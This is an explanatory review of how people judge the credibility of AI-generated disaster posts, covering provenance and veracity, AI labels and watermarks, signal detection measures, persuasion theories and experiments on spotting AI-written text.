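# Surface credibility cues, labels and the detection of AI-generated disaster content

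## What AI-generated disaster content is, and how judgement of it is measured

Disaster content is any post, picture, video or alert, true or false, about a flood, fire, storm, earthquake or other sudden emergency. It counts as AI-generated if someone used a generative AI tool, such as a chatbot or an image generator, to make all or much of it. People usually judge disaster content at a glance, by its spelling, its realism or the name of the account that posted it. These signs once took some skill or effort to produce convincingly, but generative AI now lets people produce several of them with almost no effort.

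A typical example followed the flash floods and mudslides that struck Nepal on 26 August 2026. A Facebook account with more than a million followers posted a picture of a house still standing, captioned "This home in Nuwakot, Nepal survived a flood that swept the valley away". The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found in *Fake image of Nepal house goes viral* (2026) that OpenAI's tools had generated the picture, but that a very similar real house had survived.

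### Provenance and veracity

The post raises separate questions of provenance and veracity. Provenance is how and by whom a piece of content was made, including whether AI made it. Veracity is whether the claim in the content is true. AI made the Nuwakot picture, but its veracity depends on which claim a reader has in mind. A house in Nuwakot did withstand the flood, but the picture is not a photograph of it. *The green building that wouldn't fall* (Stephen N R, 2026) also reports the debunking of a viral claim that the real house was a "pastor's house".

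Crossing the two questions gives four combinations, and a disaster produces all of them.

Disaster content is ordinarily human-made and true, as when a resident films floodwater and describes it correctly. Much of what circulated from Nepal was of this kind.

False content made by people is often old footage with a new caption. In *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, a fact-check for the Australian Associated Press, Nicholas traced one "Nepal" video with more than 360,000 views to a landslide in Atami, Japan, in July 2021. Whoever posted it had reversed the clip but made no other changes. Another clip came from a 2025 mudslide in India. A third post used real footage of the Nepal landslide but blamed the disaster on HAARP, an atmospheric research station in Alaska. Software that looks for traces of AI would find none in these posts.

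When most people worry about AI and disasters, they have in mind content that is both AI-made and false. For example, Nicholas found a dramatic before-and-after picture of a ruined town, made with an OpenAI image generator, which dozens of accounts had republished. Genuine officials can also publish false AI-made content without intending to deceive anyone. After Hurricane Isaias reached the US Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager asked a chatbot for a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten Alabama, and published the result, which was meteorologically wrong. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, attributes the story to Laura Myers of the University of Alabama, who said the manager was trying to get people to focus on the risk in his county.

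The remaining combination is content that is both AI-made and true. For example, a woman trapped by a flood who speaks only Nepali might use a chatbot to translate her plea for help into English. The message an English-speaking rescuer reads would be AI-generated but true. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, count multilingual communication and accessibility tools among the uses that blanket suspicion of AI could hold back. They argue that "synthetic does not mean false", and a visible AI label gives a reader no information about truth.

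Their argument works better for text than for pictures. Anyone who presents a picture as footage implies that a camera recorded the scene, which is false if AI made the picture, whatever happened in the valley. The translated plea includes no such claim. Full Fact could therefore call the Nuwakot image a fake and confirm in the same verdict that the house survived. A picture's provenance affects its veracity when the picture is offered as evidence, but hardly at all when it is only an illustration.

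Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested all four combinations with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each post paired a human-made or AI-made image with a true or false claim, on topics from politics to lifestyle news. The researchers took the posts from fact-checking sites but could not find enough true claims with AI-made images, so they rewrote the captions of false posts with AI-made images to make the claims true. True claims with AI-made images were probably scarce there because fact-checkers mostly collect what looks false, so their archives will make honest uses of AI seem rarer than they are.

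### Why disasters are a hard setting

Disaster content is hard to judge partly because false videos appear so quickly. The debris flow in Nepal reached the valley floor at about 8:30 a.m., and *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (Borkotoky, 2026) reports that the first misattributed video was online by lunchtime. Social media had filled with dramatic clips within hours, according to The Kathmandu Post's *In disaster aftermath, Nepal battles a flood of misinformation* (2026). Some showed other disasters, some had been digitally manipulated, and several appeared to be entirely AI-generated.

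Official information was limited. On 27 August the count stood at 160 confirmed dead and 558 missing, while a Spanish-language post on X claimed that thousands had died. Four days later Borkotoky put the toll at at least 616. Someone who saw the Spanish post on the 27th could have called its figure unsupported but could hardly have ruled it out, because the authorities did not yet know the extent of the disaster. Bittle reports that most emergency managers are poor at communicating quickly with the public, using jargon and leaving out things they assume people know. In a companion article, *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* (2026), Bittle describes rumours that spread too fast for emergency managers to keep up with and that slow down relief.

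Emotion is another factor. The Kathmandu Post describes families searching desperately for missing relatives while users posted invented scenes for views and money. Someone looking for a relative has good reason to watch each new clip and little patience for checking where it came from.

Disasters differ from ordinary news mainly in that believing a false report and doubting a true one can both do harm. A person who believes a false evacuation order leaves home for nothing, may block a road that others need, and may take the next order less seriously. False warnings are common enough. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) described a run of viral videos, each with an alarming, made-up weather alert for a single US state. But believing nothing is no protection, because a person who ignores a true evacuation order may die. People may also wrongly doubt victims. After heavy rain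 flooded thousands of tents in Gaza in November 2026, an AI-made picture of a film crew around a flooded tent circulated as proof that the media were staging the suffering of children, as Driver reports in *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship*. Anyone who took that picture as real would have gone on to doubt true reports.

### The signs that people can see

People rely on signs they can take in quickly. For news in general, *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) lists the source, the fonts, the links, the quality of the pictures and the tone of the text. A surface cue is any feature that a reader can judge without checking the claim itself. Platforms and toolmakers also add their own marks. The table lists the signs that matter most for disaster content and the question each can help answer.

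| Sign | What it is | Bears on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | Spelling, grammar, fluency and tone | Neither question directly; readers may take polish for care or authority |
| Realism | How closely a picture or video resembles camera footage | Provenance |
| Sender | The account, person or organisation that appears to have issued the message, whether or not it really did | Veracity, if the sender is genuine and well informed |
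| Verification badge | A symbol beside an account name that signals confirmed identity or, on some platforms, a paid subscription | The identity of the sender, at most |
| AI label | A visible notice that AI made or altered the content | Provenance |
| Warning | A visible notice that the content is false, misleading or disputed | Veracity |
| Provenance credential | Signed data, attached to a file, that records its origin and edits | Provenance |
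| Watermark | A mark inside generated content, visible or detectable only by software, that shows which tool made it | Provenance |

AI labels and warnings can look similar on a screen. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) distinguishes them with two terms from earlier research. Process-based labels, such as AI labels, describe how someone produced the content, while harm-based labels, such as warnings, indicate that it may mislead. Both would fit the false before-and-after picture from Nepal, but only a warning would fit the Atami video, and only an AI label would fit the translated plea.

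The main standard for provenance credentials comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Each credential is a cryptographically signed set of statements about when and where a file originated, which tools changed it and whether AI was involved. A valid credential shows that this record is intact and that a recognised party signed it, but C2PA states that it does not establish that the statements are true. It can still help with veracity indirectly, since a credential on the Atami footage would have given the date to anyone who opened it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that a screenshot removes credentials, and that a platform that does not support the standard may also remove them.

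Watermarks are embedded in the content itself, for instance as tiny changes to pixels, and can survive some of the processing that removes a credential. OpenAI's detection software found a SynthID watermark in the before-and-after picture. But Germani and Spitale cite experiments in which attackers erased up to 99 per cent of a watermark's signal, and others in which attackers added forged watermarks to genuine human work. Finding no watermark is therefore weak evidence that a camera took the picture.

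### Discernment and response bias

Someone may reject a false post because they can tell true from false, or because they reject nearly everything. The share of posts that people judge correctly is the natural measure of whether one of these signs helps them, but it mixes up these two explanations. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, argues for separating them with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists first used to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise.

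A judgement of a post can turn out in four ways, which *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* sets out for true and false information. Believing a true claim is a hit and rejecting it is a miss. Believing a false claim is a false alarm and rejecting it is a correct rejection. Let H be the share of true claims that a person believes, and FA the share of false claims that the person believes. Then:

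d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 0.5 gives 0, larger shares give positive values and smaller shares give negative ones. The formulas are based on a model in which every post leaves an impression of being more or less true, and the impressions of true posts and of false posts form two overlapping bell curves of the same width.

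Discernment, d', is the distance between the centres of the curves. A person who scores zero believes true and false posts equally often. Someone who believes 99 per cent of true posts and 1 per cent of false ones scores 4.65.

Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold above which a person says "true". Zero means no lean either way, a positive value means a lean towards disbelief, and a negative value means a lean towards belief. A person who believes 99 per cent of both the true and the false items has a c of −2.33 and a d' of zero.

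The separation would matter, for example, if an emergency agency ran a campaign about AI fakes and tested the same people before and after it.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True posts believed (H) | 60% | 50% |
| False posts believed (FA) | 40% | 30% |
| z(H) | 0.253 | 0.000 |
| z(FA) | −0.253 | −0.524 |
| Discernment, d' | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Response bias, c | 0.00 | 0.26 |

Belief in false posts has fallen by a quarter, from 40% to 30%, but belief in true posts has also fallen by ten points, from 60% to 50%. Discernment has barely changed, while c has risen from 0 to 0.26, so people have become more sceptical but no better at judging. The agency might well announce the fall in false belief as a success, but if one of the true posts was an evacuation order, 50 people in every 100 now believe it, down from 60.

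An experiment that tests only false posts cannot detect harm to true ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that an earlier study of labels on AI-made images had this limitation because it used only misleading images.

The pattern in the example also appears in real data, though the data concern general news and politics rather than disasters. Bad News is an online game that trains players to recognise misinformation by having them produce it. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham of all the available experiments on the game. In all but two cases, the game made players more inclined to call news false without making them better at telling true from false. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar side effect of fact-checks, media literacy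 tips and news coverage of misinformation, based on survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

The opposite pattern also occurs, with discernment falling while overall trust stays the same. This can happen under time pressure, which is common in disasters. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people judged news headlines with or without a time limit. Time pressure reduced discernment and modestly lowered accuracy, from 72.7 to 69.6 per cent, but did not make people more trusting or more suspicious overall. The experiment tested only headlines, and someone deciding whether to leave home in a disaster has much more to deal with than limited time.

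Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people rate true news as clearly more accurate than false news and lean slightly towards scepticism. Only 6 per cent of the participants were in Asia and 2 per cent in Africa, so the result is weak evidence of how people in Nepal judge a flood video. The posts that Höltervennhoff and colleagues used were harder to judge. Participants who saw no AI labels had an average d' of 0.47, close to the invented figures above. Across all groups, c was also 0.47, a marked lean towards disbelief.

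A positive c is not a fault in itself, because the best threshold depends on how common false posts are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Doubting a remarkable picture of a house does little harm, even if the picture is real. Doubting a real evacuation order can be fatal, so a sensible person should act on one with much weaker evidence.

The same formulas work for provenance, with H as the share of AI-made items that a person calls AI-made and FA as the share of human-made items that the person calls AI-made. A person who scores high on provenance can still score low on veracity. If AI made half of the true posts and half of the false ones, a viewer who always recognises AI content, disbelieves all of it and believes everything else would believe half of the true posts and half of the false ones, giving a d' for veracity of zero. If AI instead made 80 per cent of the false posts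 and 20 per cent of the true ones, the same viewer's d' would be 1.68. How much it helps to spot AI therefore depends on the mix of content in the feed. After the Nepal flood, that mix included both recycled footage and AI fakes from the first hours.

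## Theories of how people judge credibility, and what they predict when fluent text is cheap

Clean spelling or an official logo can help someone judge a flood post, depending on how the person uses the cue and how reliably it still indicates that a post is true. Psychologists have studied how people use such cues in persuasion since at least the early 1950s. Generative AI mostly changes how reliable the cues are. Brunswik's lens model (an older theory of perception) and the theory of costly signals help explain that change. Nearly all of this work predates generative AI and only a little of it concerns disasters, so it offers predictions about AI-generated disaster content rather than findings.

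### Careful thought and shortcuts

By the early 1970s, experiments on persuasion had produced contradictory results. An expert speaker persuaded people in some experiments, made no difference in others and put people off in a few. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) attributes the contradictions to differences in elaboration, which is how much thought people give to weighing a message's arguments against what they already know about the issue. In one example, the US Treasury secretary proposes a tax reform. One person goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks their own taxes under the new rules. Another supports the plan because the secretary seems credible. The first person's careful scrutiny is called the central route to persuasion. The second person takes the peripheral route, relying on simple features such as the speaker's credibility,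 which are called peripheral cues.

People scrutinise a message more when they have the motivation and ability to do so. They think harder about matters that affect them, but distraction, ignorance of the subject or a confusing message can stop them. As motivation or ability falls, people rely more on cues and less on arguments. Opinions they form through scrutiny last longer and resist counter-arguments better. If that holds in disasters, an agency should find it easier to correct a rumour that people believed because of a logo than one they believed after weighing the arguments.

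In this model, no feature of a message has a fixed role. An AI label on a flood picture could work as an argument (no camera recorded this scene), as a cue to dismiss the picture because AI pictures are generally bad, or as a prompt to read the caption more carefully. This flexibility makes the model hard to refute unless researchers say beforehand which role they expect the label to play.

The heuristic-systematic model appeared at about the same time. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or disparaged undergraduates. The administrator then argued for a policy, such as a change from semesters to trimesters, with either two arguments or six. Among students who expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, six arguments were more persuasive than two, and liking the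 administrator made no difference. Students who expected to discuss something else were persuaded more when they liked the administrator, and the number of arguments made no difference.

*A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) describes the model that grew from this experiment. Systematic processing is careful, effortful thought about all the available information. Heuristic processing takes cues that are easy to spot and applies rules learned from experience, such as "experts know best" or "consensus implies correctness".

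The model also includes a rule for when people stop thinking. Each person has a sufficiency threshold, which is how confident they want to be in a particular judgement. They try shortcuts first because these take less effort, and turn to careful thought only if they are still less confident than they want to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone wants to be 60 per cent sure of a celebrity rumour before repeating it. A familiar news logo makes them 70 per cent sure, so they look no further. If they want to be 95 per cent sure of an evacuation order before leaving their house, the same logo leaves them 25 points short.

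Chaiken and Ledgerwood add that the two kinds of processing can happen at the same time, and they criticise the elaboration likelihood model for treating its routes as mutually exclusive. This criticism is too harsh, because Petty and Cacioppo (1986) describe a continuum with the two routes at its ends.

Miriam Metzger, a communication researcher, applied these ideas to the web in *Making sense of credibility on the Web* (2007). Metzger and Flanagin (2015) summarise her model in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*. In it, motivation is a person's awareness of how bad information could harm them. Ability includes knowledge, training in how to evaluate information, and time. People with enough of both evaluate a page analytically, for instance by double-checking facts, while the rest rely on its design or their gut feeling. In a survey of 3,991 American adults, respondents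 reported using both strategies. In other research, though, internet users said they verified what they found only "rarely" to "occasionally", and usually in whatever way took the least effort.

### High stakes and little time

People in a flood care intensely about the truth but lack the time and attention they need to work it out. Petty and Cacioppo argue that a highly motivated person who lacks the ability to scrutinise a message may have to rely on simple cues such as the credibility of the source. Metzger's model implies the same, because a shortage of time lowers ability. Both therefore predict that people in a disaster will rely on surface cues even though they care about the truth.

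In the heuristic-systematic model, high stakes raise the confidence people want in a judgment. Here no shortcut supplies that confidence and people cannot think the matter through, so the model predicts that they will feel uncomfortable, hesitate and look for more cues. That hesitation is dangerous when an evacuation order is real, since someone who waits to be 95 per cent sure may wait too long.

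Cues can also affect people who think carefully. In an experiment by Chaiken and Maheswaran, described by Chaiken and Ledgerwood, participants read a favourable description of an invented answering machine, attributed either to *Consumer Reports*, a respected testing magazine, or to a promotional pamphlet from the discount chain Kmart. The arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Participants who thought their opinion hardly mattered relied on the source and ignored the arguments. Those who thought it mattered relied on the arguments when these conflicted with the source. But when the arguments were ambiguous, these participants had more favourable thoughts about the machine if the description was attributed to the magazine rather than to Kmart.

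Early reports from a disaster are mostly ambiguous, like the uncertain death tolls on the day after the Nepal flood. Stopping to think about such a report may therefore make someone more likely to believe it if it carries a forged agency logo. This is only a plausible extension of the experiment, which was about an answering machine and in which nobody was frightened or in a hurry.

Besides accuracy, people can be motivated by the wish to protect a belief they already hold. Chaiken and Ledgerwood call this defence motivation, and say it leads people to choose whichever heuristic supports that belief. A resident who badly wants to stay at home might trust an expert who expects the levee to hold, but dismiss another who expects it to fail on the grounds that experts always exaggerate.

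### The single-route objection

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) dispute the assumption, shared by both models, that persuasion works in two qualitatively different ways. In their unimodel, cues and arguments are both evidence. A person who thinks "the weather service issued this, and the weather service is usually right" is reasoning in the same way as one who thinks "the river has risen two metres, and a rise like that flooded us last time". Kruglanski and Thompson also point out that earlier experiments tended to use short, simple cues and long, demanding arguments, so the apparent difference between cues and arguments may have been due to how hard the material was to process.

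Petty and Cacioppo's model already answers part of this criticism, because it places scrutiny on a continuum and allows a fact about the source to serve as an argument. Defenders can also cite the XT-100 experiment, where the magazine's name affected unmotivated readers directly, without changing their thoughts about the product. That looks like a different process from weighing evidence. These points answer the charge that the models are rigid, but not the objection about difficulty, which needs experiments that vary how hard a cue is to take in.

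Some of the evidence from the web is hard to sort into two modes. *The Role of Motivation in Credibility Evaluations of Online Information*, a student thesis by Maas, found that even strongly motivated participants never evaluated a page systematically. They searched only in scientific search engines, which is a shortcut, though a well-chosen one. As a student thesis, the study can at most raise a doubt about Metzger's model.

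These theorists disagree mainly about what evidence a hurried person can use in a disaster. All of them would expect that person to rely on evidence that is easy to process. But if Kruglanski and Thompson are right, a short, concrete fact such as "Bridge Road is under water" could influence that person as much as a logo, and people would hardly use a provenance credential that takes four taps to open, however good its information.

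### Noticing a cue and interpreting it

The dual-process models explain when people rely on cues, but not which ones. Fogg (2003), in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, proposed that a feature of a website affects its credibility only if the user notices it and then makes a judgement about it. He writes this as a product:

prominence × interpretation = credibility impact

Prominence is the likelihood that a person notices a feature, and interpretation is the value, good or bad, that the person gives it. If either is zero, the feature has no effect. People notice and interpret one feature after another until they are satisfied or reach the limit of their time or skill.

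Fogg used the theory to reconcile two studies of privacy policies. In one, people surveyed by telephone rated the policies as important to a site's credibility. In the other, researchers sent people to real websites, where hardly anyone noticed the policies and they had virtually no effect. Research on AI labels faces the same problem. A survey that shows people a label and asks what they make of it measures only how they interpret it, and the label may have no effect in a feed where people scroll past it.

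People often judge a website's credibility by its appearance. *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (Fogg and colleagues, 2002) collected comments from 2,684 people who had each compared two live websites. The site's "design look" came up in 46.1 per cent of the comments, more than any other feature.

Fogg also cites a 1999 undergraduate thesis which found that typing errors hurt a page's credibility more when readers needed information more critically. This is hard to reconcile with the elaboration likelihood model if errors are only peripheral cues, because the model predicts that such cues matter less to motivated readers. Fogg's explanation is that motivated readers notice more errors. They may also have treated errors as real evidence of carelessness. In a disaster, readers would notice more errors because they are highly motivated but fewer because they are in a hurry,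 and the theory doesn't predict which effect is larger.

People interpret what they see using heuristics, or rules of thumb, and *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) describes those that technology itself brings to mind. The name stands for four features of digital media: modality (text, sound or video), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Each feature can supply cues that trigger a heuristic, if the cue is present when people make the judgement and the heuristic comes easily to mind and seems relevant. For instance, a counter showing a million views can make people think that so many viewers are unlikely to be wrong.

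Two of these heuristics are directly relevant to AI-made content. Under the realism heuristic, which an interview published by Project Information Literacy summarizes as "seeing is believing", people trust video more than text. Under the machine heuristic, which concerns agency, people assume that a story chosen by a machine must be objective and free of ideological bias (Sundar, quoted in Waddell, 2026, *The effects of AI attribution, source priming and story topic*). An AI label might therefore make an earthquake bulletin more credible. But Sundar was writing in 2008 about machines that select stories, and people now know that machines also invent them. Waddell also cautions that heuristics vary in their influence. Readers today might well apply a newer rule, that AI content is fake, and the MAIN model does not specify which rule will prevail.

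Metzger, Flanagin and Medders (2010), in *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online*, held focus groups with 109 participants, most of whom said they relied on other people to judge credibility. The researchers identified six heuristics, which the table pairs with invented examples from a flood.

| Heuristic | Rule | How it could mislead after a flood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation | Prefer a source whose name you recognise | A forged alert carries the national weather service's name |
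| Endorsement | Believe what other people believe or recommend | Hundreds of accounts repost one AI-made picture |
| Consistency | Believe a claim once an independent source agrees | Five websites publish rewritten versions of a single rumour |
| Self-confirmation | Believe what fits your existing views | Residents who trust the levee share a post that calls it safe |
| Expectancy violation | Reject whatever breaks your expectations, for instance with typing errors | A rescuer's hurried, misspelt post puts readers off |
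| Persuasive intent | Distrust anyone who seems to be selling something | Readers take a genuine relief appeal for a scam |

Metzger and Flanagin suggest that expectancy violation rests partly on an "effort heuristic", the habit of valuing things by the work that went into them. With generative AI, polish no longer indicates effort, but people may keep judging by it. Expectations can also shift. *Unspectacular Feed* argues that the public has seen increasingly spectacular synthetic images of destruction, which may lead viewers to underestimate a real disaster whose photographs look ordinary by comparison.

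### Confirming a warning before acting

In most credibility experiments, participants judge a post alone and only once, but people in danger phone relatives, ask neighbours, look for a second report and look out of the window. Disaster researchers call this milling, and one would expect it from people trying to close a confidence gap.

Lindell and Perry (2012) based *The Protective Action Decision Model* on research into how people respond to hazards and disasters. In their model, a person must first receive a warning, pay attention to it and understand it. The same applies to signs in the surroundings, such as smoke, and to other people's behaviour, such as neighbours loading their cars. The person then forms a view of the threat, the possible protective actions, and the people and organisations involved, including how expert and trustworthy they are. The source of a warning therefore matters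 a great deal, but it is one of several considerations. Mileti and Peek (2000) likewise describe people in nuclear power plant emergencies forming a picture of the risk and revising it as information arrives.

This gives people at the scene an advantage over distant viewers, because they can compare a post with the river in front of them, which a chatbot cannot fake. A person abroad searching for a missing brother has only the screen, much like a participant in an online experiment, but has far more to lose.

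Milling, the searching and confirming people do before they act on a warning, delays their response. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) compared warnings of different lengths and found that longer ones made people less inclined to mill, though it measured intentions, not behavior in a real emergency. The finding is a good reason to include more detail in genuine warnings. But a chatbot can write a long, detailed and official-sounding evacuation order as easily as a short one. If readers respond to a forged order in the same way, which the study did not test, its length would discourage the checking that might expose it.

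### When a cue carries information

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked in Vienna and later at Berkeley, offered a way to separate what a cue is worth from how people use it. In his lens model, a person cannot observe the truth directly and sees it only through a set of imperfect cues, as if through a lens. Each cue has an ecological validity, which is its correlation with the truth, and a utilisation, which is its correlation with the person's judgement. If a single cue is the only thing connecting judgement to truth, accuracy is the product of the two:

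correlation of judgement with truth = validity × utilisation

To illustrate with invented values, if clean spelling has a validity of 0.4 as a cue and a reader's utilisation of it is 0.5, the reader's accuracy, measured as the correlation between their judgements and the truth, is 0.20. If fakers start using chatbots and the validity drops to zero, so does the reader's accuracy. If the validity drops to −0.2, accuracy becomes −0.10 and the reader would do better to ignore spelling. The reader uses spelling in the same way in all three cases. People learn such rules from long experience, but chatbots arrived within a few years.

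Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what a single error is worth:

odds of fake after seeing an error = odds of fake before × (share of fakes with errors ÷ share of genuine posts with errors)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that one flood post in five is fake, so the odds that a post is fake are 1 to 4 before anyone reads it. Suppose also that 30 per cent of genuine posts contain a spelling error. The table varies only the share of fake posts that contain one.

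| Fakes with errors | Genuine posts with errors | Likelihood ratio of an error | Chance that a post with an error is fake | Chance that a clean post is fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% | 13% |
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 30% | 1/6 | 4% | 25% |

When people write fakes carelessly by hand, as in the top row, an error in a post doubles the odds that it is fake. When errors are equally common in fake and genuine posts, an error doesn't change the odds. When chatbots write the fakes and only 5 per cent of them contain errors, an error cuts the odds to a sixth of what they were, so a misspelt post is more likely to be genuine than one without errors.

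In the top row, a reader who rejects every post with an error and believes all the rest believes 70 per cent of genuine posts and 40 per cent of fakes, a discernment (d') of 0.78. In the bottom row, the same reader still believes 70 per cent of genuine posts but 95 per cent of fakes, and d' falls to −1.12. The genuine posts this reader rejects would include those from witnesses typing on a phone in the rain or writing in a second language.

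Real feeds will contain both handwritten and chatbot-written fakes. If 60 per cent of handwritten fakes and 5 per cent of chatbot fakes contain errors, spelling stops helping readers identify fakes once chatbots write about 55 per cent of them. Above that share, spelling misleads readers, because fakes contain fewer errors than genuine posts. This assumes that genuine senders keep making mistakes. If witnesses and agencies also run their posts through a chatbot, genuine posts will have fewer errors too, and spelling will again not help readers tell them from fakes.

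Signalling theory, which grew up in economics and biology, explains why some cues collapse like this and others need not. Say that a sender gains b from being believed, and that a signal costs a genuine sender g and a faker f. The signal separates them when

g < b < f

so that it pays genuine senders to send it and does not pay fakers. Careful official prose once met this condition fairly well, at least against fakers who could not write it. Generative AI has brought f close to zero. Metzger and Flanagin, drawing on work by Judith Donath, list the signals that should be more reliable: those that are hard to fake, that law or social convention supports, or that are costly to obtain or imitate. They also describe the related warranting principle, under which people give more weight to information that its subject cannot easily manipulate. In one test of it, customer reviews predicted trust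 in an online shop better than the shop's own reputation or its assurance seals.

For disaster content, such signals might include a long record of accurate forecasts, or reports from several witnesses who do not know one another. If a true report is three times as likely as a false one to appear in a given source, two independent sources multiply the odds of truth by nine, but a report and a chatbot's rewrite of it multiply them by only three, the same as the report alone. Reviews and reposts have the same weakness, because the case for trusting a crowd depends on no one person controlling it, and one person can now use software to write in hundreds of voices.

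A credibility cue can be unreliable even when it is hard to acquire. The AI-made picture of the house in Nuwakot was posted by an account with more than a million followers. Building an audience that large is hard, but not much harder for someone who posts fakes. A criminal can also steal an account that took its owner years to build.

By this reasoning, AI labels that creators apply themselves are a weak signal. *Unspectacular Feed* classes them as conventional signals, which are reliable only to the extent that other people punish misuse, unlike "handicap" signals, which take too many resources to be worth faking. Only honest creators add the label, so its absence shows very little about whether content is AI-generated.

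### Rival predictions

The most pessimistic prediction is that surface cues lose all their value. If fakers and genuine senders use the same tools, spelling, tone and layout should stop differing between true and false posts, and readers who rely only on these cues should be almost unable to tell the posts apart (d' near zero). They might still be quite confident in their judgements, since nothing in the lens model implies that people notice when a cue stops being informative. Testing this requires samples of real disaster posts as well as experiments, because an experimenter who writes the posts also determines how informative the cues are.

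Cues could instead reverse, as in the bottom row of the spelling table, so that polished writing becomes a sign of a fake. Readers who penalise errors would then do worse than chance. But a reversal should be hard to sustain. Once readers learn to trust misspelt posts, fakers can easily ask a chatbot to add mistakes, and the cue's diagnostic value falls back towards zero.

Signalling theory implies that cues stay reliable when they are hard to fake. Readers who rely on a sender's record or on independent confirmation should therefore keep most of their ability to tell true reports from false ones, while readers who rely on polished writing should lose theirs. Some evidence suggests that people who care about an issue can tell good cues from poor ones. In an experiment by Darke and colleagues, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, students learned that 80 per cent of their fellow students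 supported or opposed a new exam. Students whom the exam would affect gave more weight to a poll of 1,000 students than to a poll of ten, while the others treated the polls alike. But these students were shown the sample size, whereas a phone user may need several taps to find a sender's record, and a cue that nobody notices has no effect. Badges and logos are easy to see, but their usefulness depends on how hard they are to buy or copy.

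The optimistic prediction is that labels prompt careful thought. Maheswaran and Chaiken found that people with little at stake still processed a message systematically when its parts conflicted. An AI label on a picture that looks like a photograph creates this kind of conflict, and it might lower viewers' confidence enough to make them check the caption. If so, viewers should get better at rejecting false AI-made posts while still accepting true ones, such as a translated plea for help.

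Labels may also become a shortcut if viewers apply a rule such as "AI means false". They would then doubt true posts that carry a label and might trust false posts that don't, which is known as the implied truth effect. If the machine heuristic still holds for some readers, they would instead believe labelled posts too readily. To separate careful thought from shortcuts, an experiment must include true AI-made posts and false human-made ones. It should also vary how much time people have, because under the dual-process models the same label can prompt careful thought when someone has time but a snap judgement when they are deciding whether to leave home.

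## Experiments on written text: grammar, fluency and style

Long before chatbots existed, readers found writing with bad grammar less credible. In a 2012 study of Twitter, Morris and colleagues found that non-standard grammar and some features of the sender made tweets less credible. Appelman and Schmierbach found in 2018 that grammatical errors also lowered the credibility of news articles. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) reviews earlier research showing that members of these communities judge a poster's advice by its grammar in the same way.

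These studies measured how errors affected readers' belief in a post (cue use, in the lens model's terms), but not whether posts with errors were more often false (cue validity). A reader in 2012 who distrusted a misspelt tweet about an earthquake may have been right, or may only have penalised someone who was typing in a hurry. Experiments on AI-written text have since measured both the use and the validity of such cues, though mostly as signs of whether AI wrote the text rather than whether the text is true.

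### Why most readers cannot spot AI text

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, studied the short self-descriptions that people post on Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelancing site Guru. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI, on real profiles and had the models write new ones. In six experiments, 4,600 participants read a mixture of real and AI-written profiles and judged whether a person or an AI had written each. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Neither a $3 bonus for accuracy nor feedback after each profile improved their results.

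But people agreed with one another more often than chance would produce, so they apparently shared some rules, and most of those rules were wrong. To find them, Jakesch and colleagues had another 1,300 people mark which profiles seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, and used software to measure other features. They then compared the features that made readers suspect AI with the features that AI-written profiles actually had.

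| Feature of the profile | Change in the odds that readers suspected AI | Change in the odds that AI wrote it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |

Nonsense and repetition were useful clues, and a simple rule based on those two alone would have classified 58.8 per cent of the profiles correctly, but readers combined them with misleading clues. Grammatical problems made readers suspect AI, although they appeared in 19.6 per cent of the human-written profiles and only 14.8 per cent of the AI-written ones. With equal numbers of each, a profile with such a problem had about a 43 per cent chance of being AI-written, a milder reversal than in the earlier spelling example. Readers also took the first person and talk of family as signs of a human author,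 but neither was clearly related to who wrote the profile.

Readers are easy to fool because they share the same rules for judging text. Jakesch and colleagues had the models write many more profiles, used software trained on readers' earlier answers to predict which ones would pass as human, and kept the top fifth. New readers judged 65.7 per cent of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7 per cent of the profiles that people had written. The researchers describe such text as "more human than human". They achieved this by selecting profiles that matched people's expectations, not by improving the models' writing. Someone faking pleas for rescue could do the same by choosing drafts that mention children and use contractions.

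People also found it harder to detect the AI in *A moral Turing test* after researchers used GPT-3.5 to shorten another model's answers to moral questions and add typing errors.

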